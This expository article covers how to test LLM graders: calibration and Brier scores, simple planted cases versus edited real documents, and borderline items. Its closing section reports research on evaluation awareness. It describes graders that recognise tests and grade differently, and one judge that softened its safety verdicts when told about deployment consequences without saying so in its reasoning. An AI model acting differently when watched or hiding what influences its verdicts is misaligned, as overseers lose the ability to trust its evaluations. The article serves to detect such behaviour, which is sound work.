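This grader is almost exactly right on the uniform lists. But its Brier score is 0.122, and a grader that applied Bayes' theorem would score 0.046. A random sample would hardly ever include the lists this grader does best on, since an all-yes list turns up about once in 6,650 cases.

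Bins need plenty of cases. If 100 estimates fall in a bin where the true frequency is 70%, the observed share has a 95% margin of about nine percentage points. In a simulation the tester can avoid this noise by comparing each estimate with the exact probability, because the expected Brier score has two parts:

average of (stated − exact)² + average of exact × (1 − exact)

Only the first part, 0.077 for this grader, is the grader's fault. The second is the 0.046 that nobody can avoid.

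With 20 items of this strength, about 82% of cases should get a probability below 10% or above 90%, which leaves few to test the middle of the scale. A shorter list leaves more, and with six items, 63% of cases fall between 10% and 90%.

Good results would show that the grader can turn stated odds into a probability, but not that it knows how often real repairs last. Testing that would take many real reports with known outcomes.

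### Language models and accumulating evidence

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, took their inspiration from the two-bag experiment. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. After each flip they asked for a prediction of the next one and read the model's probability for heads from its output. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the exact answer is:

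(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, this gives 16/22, or 73%. A 15–5 split justified 99.9% confidence on the checklist and more with the bags. The answer is lower here because the question is about the next flip, while the other two were about which of two hypotheses was true.

The models usually moved in the right direction, and the larger ones separated the coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Format also affected the error, which for Qwen 3B averaged 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten and 18.2 with all 100 in a single message, even though every prompt included the running totals.

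The prompt may explain some of the overshooting, because the models had to predict the next flip and answer only A or B. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is always the best guess, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on heads may be guessing sensibly rather than misjudging the coin. A tester who wants the model's estimate of how often the coin lands heads should ask for that probability explicitly.

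Another of Samanta and colleagues' tasks separates inference from prediction more clearly. The models saw 50 film ratings from one user, with the titles hidden, and had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating for another film. The researchers scored the distance between the models' probabilities and the exact ones from 0 (identical) to 100.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
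|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better than the smaller ones at recognising the user but worse at stating probabilities for the rating. Some gap between the stated probabilities and the exact calculation was unavoidable, because the models saw only average ratings for each type while the calculation used the full distributions. That doesn't easily explain why the larger models did worse than smaller models given the same information.

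In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. They tested models that had only been pre-trained, while Samanta and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

It is harder to judge how a model updates on news than on coin flips, because nobody knows the news's likelihood ratio. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) used people's forecasts as the standard. They matched 203 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news items, making 1,613 pairs. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each gave a probability before and after seeing the news, and Yuan and colleagues checked whether the probability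 moved in the same direction as the site's combined forecast.

The best model agreed with people on the direction (up, down or no real change) in only 35% of cases. When the researchers asked for the direction without any probabilities, the best result was nearly 49%. The models could evidently get more from the news than their probabilities showed. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given all the earlier news as well as the latest item.

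Yuan and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, but they used the human forecast in place of the outcome, so the score measures agreement with people. They argue that scoring against outcomes would reward a model that guessed 100% too early and happened to be right. That is true of a single question, but over many events that each have a 60% chance, always guessing 100% gets a worse average Brier score (0.40) than always guessing 60% (0.24).

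Their figures for the size of the updates are also hard to interpret. They rescaled the human forecasts with a formula that turns 90% into 70% and can't produce anything above 73%. They don't describe rescaling the models' forecasts, so a model that matched a human forecast of 90% would appear to be 20 points off.

### Confidence in single verdicts

A grader can also state how sure it is of each yes or no, and calibration is easier to check for these verdicts because people can label them. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* estimates this confidence for graders that give only a yes or no. It prompts the grader for each verdict in six different wordings and takes the majority answer. It then gives less weight in the total score to verdicts that vary between prompts, using about 2,000 labelled verdicts to set the weights.

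If v is the share of yeses among the six answers, the disagreement is 1 − v when the majority says yes and v when it says no. For each labelled verdict, the method calculates the distance between v and the correct answer (1 or 0). The weight of a new verdict is then:

(1 + number of labelled verdicts with at least this distance) / (1 + number of labelled verdicts)

For example, if five of the six answers are yes, the disagreement is 1/6. If 300 of 2,000 labelled verdicts have a disagreement of at least 1/6, the weight is 301/2,001, or about 0.15.

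The researchers tested the weights by using them to predict which of two responses people preferred. Accuracy was higher than with equal weights for all three main graders on all five benchmarks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on a difficult part of RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 75.9%. With GLM 5.3 on RubricBench, it rose only from 80.3% to 81.8%.

These weights aren't probabilities of being right. When all six answers agree, the disagreement is zero, every labelled verdict has at least that distance, and the weight is always 1. A grader that answers yes to everything under all six prompts would therefore get full weight for every verdict, however many of its labelled verdicts were wrong. The method guarantees only that, if the labelled verdicts resemble the new ones, the chance that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, and likewise for any other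 threshold.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested stated probabilities directly. JEV is a commercial grader that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. They compared JEV with other graders on thousands of labelled cases, using the Brier score and ten bins. On 3,744 cases where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra 94.4%. When JEV was wrong about which of two responses was better, its confidence was at least 90% in 12–21% of cases, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6.

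That pattern didn't hold for long prose with no reference text to check against, where every LLM grader Li and colleagues tested was close to chance but still confident. They therefore recommend using labelled cases from the material being graded to set the confidence threshold below which a stronger grader takes over. With about 100 labels, a cautious rule for choosing the threshold reduced the risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

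## Why a grader that passes may still grade badly

The table shows what five kinds of grader would do with the 20-item checklist, on average over many runs.

| Grader | Yes verdicts, all-yes document | Yes verdicts, all-no document | Yes verdicts, document with 15 yes and 5 no | H − F within the 15/5 document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
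| Impression grader | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| Partial reader (H = 0.95, F = 0.35) | 95% | 35% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 75% | 1 |

The all-no document alone exposes a grader that always says yes. Either the all-yes or the all-no document exposes a grader that flips a coin, because it gets 15 or more of 20 items right only about 2% of the time. The partial reader makes one mistake on the all-yes document and seven on the all-no document, so a tester who used only the all-yes document would probably pass it. To tell the impression grader from the perfect reader, a tester has to compare the verdicts on a mixed document with the key, item by item.

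A grader may always say yes because of a bug in the code that reads its verdicts, even if its model works. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tests whether models abandon their answers when a user objects. The judge's first run produced 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect", because the program that read the verdicts looked for CORRECT first and found it inside INCORRECT. The researchers noticed the bug because a model with 1.5 billion parameters couldn't have answered every trivia question correctly, and they had already read some of its wrong answers. One all-no document would have revealed the bug without that knowledge.

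A grader in the bottom row has graded all of these particular documents correctly. Several studies have tested graders on both simple and more realistic cases, so we can check how well passing the simple ones predicts performance on the realistic ones.

### Six simple cases and 900 real answers

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested seven judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question contains a hallucination. The instructions told the judges to flag an answer that contradicted the reference answer or included a false detail, such as a wrong date, but not one that merely added true information. Each judge first got six simple cases:

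- a correct answer;
- a correct answer with a true addition;
- a correct answer with a false addition;
- a wrong answer with an invented detail;
- a plain wrong answer;
- a refusal or an admission of uncertainty.

All seven judges got all six right. They then used the same instructions to judge 900 answers written by three small models and labelled by a person. In the table, a yes verdict means "contains a hallucination", and the rates are calculated from the published error counts.

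| Judge | Simple cases | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6/6 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6/6 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6/6 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6/6 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6/6 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6/6 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6/6 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Llama-3-8B passed the simple cases but missed about two-thirds of the hallucinations. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.218 for Llama-3-8B on one model's answers to 0.779 for GPT-5.4 on another's. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers had a κ of 0.808.

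Six simple cases are so few that a judge that gets them all right could still have an error rate of up to 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But luck alone can't explain why all seven judges passed. If the six cases had been as hard as the real answers, and all errors had been independent, all seven judges would have passed only about once in 8,500 attempts, so the simple cases must have been easier than the real answers.

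Length was probably one reason. The three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (word fragments), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Planted passages of one or two sentences are near the short end of that range, where the judges disagreed with the labels less often.

Simple cases can still expose a badly written instruction. Valjakka and colleagues also tried a prompt that counted any claim missing from the reference as a hallucination. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had accepted. A single planted answer containing a true claim missing from the reference would probably have shown the problem.

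### Judges that treat identical answers correctly

Usami and colleagues had judges compare pairs of identical answers, which should end in a tie, and pairs of unequal ones. They used two sets of instructions. The neutral set asked for the better answer, while the strict set told the judge to choose only if one answer had a material advantage. The table shows the results for 102 identical pairs and 102 unequal pairs. The judges saw each unequal pair in both orders, giving 204 comparisons of unequal answers.

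| Judge | Instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer | Called a tie | Chose the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 0 | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | strict | 0 | 183 | 2 | 19 |
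| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 |

With the strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B kept its perfect record on identical pairs but lost 48 of its 168 right choices, mostly to extra ties. Its wrong choices also fell, from 35 to 16, so the extra ties might be acceptable in jobs where a wrong choice does more harm than a tie. Some ties may even be reasonable, since the benchmark's label for the better answer doesn't directly measure what people prefer. With Qwen3.6, however, the strict instructions increased both ties and wrong choices.

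gpt-oss-120b had the opposite result. With neutral instructions it chose the better answer 89% of the time, but it preferred one of two identical answers twice. Usami and colleagues required evidence that the true rate of such preferences was below 5%. Two in 102 leaves it as high as 6%, so the judge failed that test without any proof that it was actually bad.

Pooling results from different kinds of input can hide where a fault lies. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but preferred one answer in all 80 pairs where both were blank (40 empty and 40 containing only spaces). The pooled false-preference rate is 67%, which looks like a serious fault in judging text, although the judge made no such mistake on ordinary text. The 80 failures also came from only two distinct prompts, each repeated 40 times. A tester should give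 separate results for the all-no report, the museum guide and any blank document.

A grader can also do well on average but badly on one type of item. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B on 485 further pairs, and it passed both tests overall. With strict instructions, it chose the better answer in 80% of all comparisons, but in only 38% of those in the category about following precise instructions, compared with 88% in the other categories combined. On the incident checklist, a grader could be almost perfect on dates and numbers but fail on causes, so H and F are worth calculating separately for each type that has enough items.

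### Yes/no verdicts and graded scales

A grader that does well on yes/no items may do worse when it has to give a mark. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on two yes/no benchmarks about harmful content, HarmBench and FORTRESS, and on student essays from the PERSUADE collection, scored from 1 to 6. On average, the judges gave the expected verdict on 65% of HarmBench items and 70% of FORTRESS items, but on only 48% of the essays. They conclude that judges that look stable on yes/no tasks degrade substantially on graded scales.

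Their figures support this only weakly. Random guessing gets 50% on a yes/no question and 17% on a six-point scale. If we assume the judges read some cases and guessed evenly on the rest, they read about 30% of the cases in HarmBench, 41% in FORTRESS and 37% of the essays, which puts the essays in the middle. The essay judges were also seldom far off. On essays written to match each score level, their scores were wrong by 0.23 to 0.48 points on average, and correlated with the intended scores at 0.90 to 0.96.

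Most of the tests used only about ten samples, and comparisons between them can mislead. Judges matched the expected essay score 35–53% of the time after changes to layout alone, compared with 60% after paraphrasing. Dev and colleagues interpret this difference as sensitivity to formatting. But when the judges scored unedited essays repeatedly, they matched only 37.5% of the time, so many of the mismatches after layout changes would probably have occurred anyway.

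Their most worrying result for a yes/no checklist comes from FORTRESS. The judges averaged 83% when they saw the same responses repeatedly, but only 50% on responses rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. Reviewers had accepted the rewrites, but some may still have failed to reverse the verdict.

*BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models will "prove" false theorems, allows a cleaner comparison because the judge and the task stay the same. The judge, Grok-4-Fast, assigned proofs to the right category 88% of the time. Its accuracy was 96% when the categories were merged into two, accepting the false theorem or not accepting it. About two-thirds of its mistakes were therefore between categories that the merge combined. Those mistakes matter to a developer who awards partial credit, but they don't change the yes/no verdict.

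How well an LLM grader agrees with humans also depends on the scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human and LLM scores agreed most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. The tester should therefore use the scale that the grader will use in practice.

### Judges that fail on "Yes" and "Sure"

A grader can also agree fairly well with people on ordinary answers and still fail on very simple ones. Thakur and colleagues found this in 2024 by giving their trivia judges four kinds of dummy answer. One copied a reference answer word for word, so it was always right. The other three were "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question, all of which were always wrong.

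The LLM judges mostly rejected dummy answers that just repeated the question, but several accepted "Yes" or "Sure", and some even rejected an exact copy of the reference answer. Llama-2 70B misjudged a significant number of these dummy answers, although it agreed reasonably well with people on real answers (Scott's π of 0.69).

Thakur and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant answer may confuse a judge about what to evaluate, so that it might evaluate the reference answer instead and rightly mark that as correct. A simpler possibility is that Llama-2 70B outputs yes when uncertain, since its estimated yes-guessing rate was 0.99. Neither explanation accounts for the verdicts on answers that repeated the question, which are just as irrelevant as "Sure". Perhaps the words "Yes" and "Sure" encouraged a favourable verdict.

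These judges are now old, but the result explains why simple tests are still needed even when a judge agrees well with people. The real trivia answers were mostly plausible names and dates, so the judges had little chance to fail this way. Usami and colleagues note that some judges have also given high marks to constant or contentless answers.

### Planted cases are clearer than real ones

*RealMath-Eval* provides the best evidence that artificial cases make a grader look more accurate than it is. Four judges scored 224 solutions by high-school students and 224 by language models imitating students on the same problems. Human experts set the correct scores for both groups.

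| Judge | Exact score on artificial solutions | Exact score on students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

Gemini's ten-point lead over Qwen on artificial solutions disappeared on the students' work, so the artificial solutions would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. People could grade the students' work fairly consistently, since a second person gave the expert's exact score on 82% of a sample of 50 solutions and was never two or more points off.

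Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main cause of Gemini's grading errors. The researchers took 72 student solutions that Gemini had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. Gemini still misjudged 64 of them by that much. The eight improvements may be partly due to chance, since a few of the worst errors would probably shrink if Gemini scored the same solutions again. The researchers also found that the models' mistakes were tightly clustered, while the students' mistakes were more varied and harder for a language model to predict.

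Usami and colleagues found a similar gap between simple constructed cases and benchmark questions. They built 96 programming items from eight templates and asked judges to choose between a correct program and a faulty one. gpt-oss-120b was right every time, compared with 87–89% on the benchmark, and Qwen3.8 was right about 96% of the time, compared with about 90%. The subject and the instructions also differed, so the artificial origin of the items may not be the only cause of the gap.

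The remedy is to edit real documents. *C2-Faith* (2026) took step-by-step mathematical solutions in which people had checked every step, and used a language model to replace one step in the middle with a plausible but illogical one. Three judges then looked for the fault. All three caught it in 79.8% of the edited solutions, and at least one missed it in the rest. This result is more useful than a perfect score because the tester can read the missed edits and see what they have in common.

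For the incident checklist, the tester could take a published report that gives a repair deadline and delete every mention of the deadline. Only the verdict on the deadline item should change, so the tester needs the right answer to that item before and after the edit, not a full answer key. The rest of the report keeps the vagueness, repetition and irrelevant detail that invented passages lack.

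Edited documents don't measure how often the grader is right on the ordinary mix of reports, so people need to grade some of those. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to correct most of the correctable error in a grader's severity. Averaging repeated calls to the grader could not replace the human scores. Rerunning the same documents on a schedule also makes sense, because companies change the models behind their services. One upgrade shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and a check with 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the study.

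LLM graders sometimes do well on real documents. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tried 171 combinations of models and instructions on a practical computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. The best combination was wrong by 1.64 marks out of 35 on average, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. Its result is probably partly luck, since it was the best of 171, so a fair estimate would need a new exam. Good results can also be fragile. In the same experiment, adding the sentence "never give partial credit" made two of three models stop grading. A tester who runs a few planted documents after every change to the instructions should notice a collapse like that immediately.

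### Extremes are easier than the middle

Uniform documents test a grader where it is most likely to succeed. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used a checklist of ten yes/no items to grade 304 answers to two biology questions. It compared GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, smaller models trained for this task and a second human expert with the expert who had set the key.

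All the AI graders did well on answers that had earned a yes on every item or on none, but worse on answers in between. The second human expert was about equally accurate throughout. With only two worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o got at least three verdicts out of ten wrong, on average, for answers with four to six yeses in the key. The problem was less severe with six to ten examples and in the specially trained models.

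This pattern is informative because a grader with a fixed H and F can't produce it. For an answer with k yeses in the key, the expected number of wrong verdicts would be:

k(1 − H) + (10 − k)F

This changes linearly from k = 0 to k = 10, so the middle can't be worse than both ends. H or F must therefore depend on the answer as a whole. An impression grader's errors would also peak in the middle, with an average of five wrong verdicts there and none at either end. But the graders got a separate prompt for each item, so they couldn't have been copying their earlier verdicts. Half-right students may also write sentences that are harder for a model to interpret.

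Human graders sometimes find borderline answers difficult too. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), human graders and GPT-4o agreed on clearly right and clearly wrong physics answers but much less on borderline ones, where the human graders at first also disagreed with one another. A checklist improved GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders when the prompt had no worked example. With one example, GPT-4o's agreement with them on borderline answers fell sharply, even though they now agreed well with one another.

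A grader can reject clearly wrong answers and still accept partly right ones that it should reject. The LLM judges in Thakur and colleagues' study had to reject any incomplete answer. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" and "Mary" where the question called for Edward VI and Mary I. An all-no document in which every fact is completely missing would not test for this error.

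A grader that scores from 0 to 100 might correctly give the uniform documents 0 and 100, yet rarely use the ends of the scale for real work. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), 97% of the scores that 18 models gave to real essays were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The typical model scored the shortest essays 0.52 points too high and the longest 0.78 points too low. Bunching scores toward the middle would produce this pattern, because people gave longer essays higher scores.

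Outside influences on a grader are also hard to detect with clear-cut cases. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three judges labeled the same responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of borderline responses as unsafe, down from 33.1%, when it was told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of people. For plain refusals, no judge's rate changed by more than 1.3 percentage points. The judges had flagged almost no refusals to begin with, so the rate had very little room to fall.

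Borderline items leave room for the verdict to go either way. The tester can write passages such as "Engineers hope to finish the permanent repair over the summer" and ask whether the report gives a deadline. These belong in a separate set, because readers may reasonably disagree about them. If seven out of ten readers say yes to each passage, no single verdict is right, but a grader that says yes to every one is more lenient than the readers. The tester can then run the same passages with different file names, instructions or neighbouring text to see which changes affect the grader's verdicts.

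### Recognising a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and grade more carefully than usual. Planted reports contain many clues that they are tests. For example, real companies rarely admit in 20 places in one report that something is unknown.

So far the evidence comes mainly from models answering questions rather than grading. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses from each of ten model versions for signs that the model had detected it was being tested or observed. About 97% of Qwen's responses were rated 0 out of 100, while many responses from later training stages of Olmo 3 were rated near 100. These ratings also come from an LLM grader, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that testers can't assume one model behaves like another.

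If the grader writes out its reasoning, the tester can look for remarks about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 that counts remarks about a simulated environment as signs of recognition. Graders need a stricter definition of recognition because their job is to evaluate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that routine reasoning about a supplied answer can look like awareness of being tested. "I need to evaluate whether this report gives a deadline" is harmless, but "this report looks as if someone made it up to test me" is a reason to distrust the score.

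A grader may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words about the consequences they had described and found none, even though those descriptions had changed its verdicts. Their experiment suggests that a better check is to grade the same reports with and without a sentence saying they are part of a test, and count how many verdicts change. If none do, either the grader grades the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it had already detected the test without the sentence.

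The tester can avoid most clues that reveal a test by mixing edited real reports into the grader's ordinary work, with the usual instructions, file names and format. If the grader catches fewer deleted deadlines there than in the planted reports, it may have recognized the planted reports as a test, or the real reports may be harder. Running the same edited reports in an obvious test session helps separate these explanations, because the reports are equally difficult in both settings.
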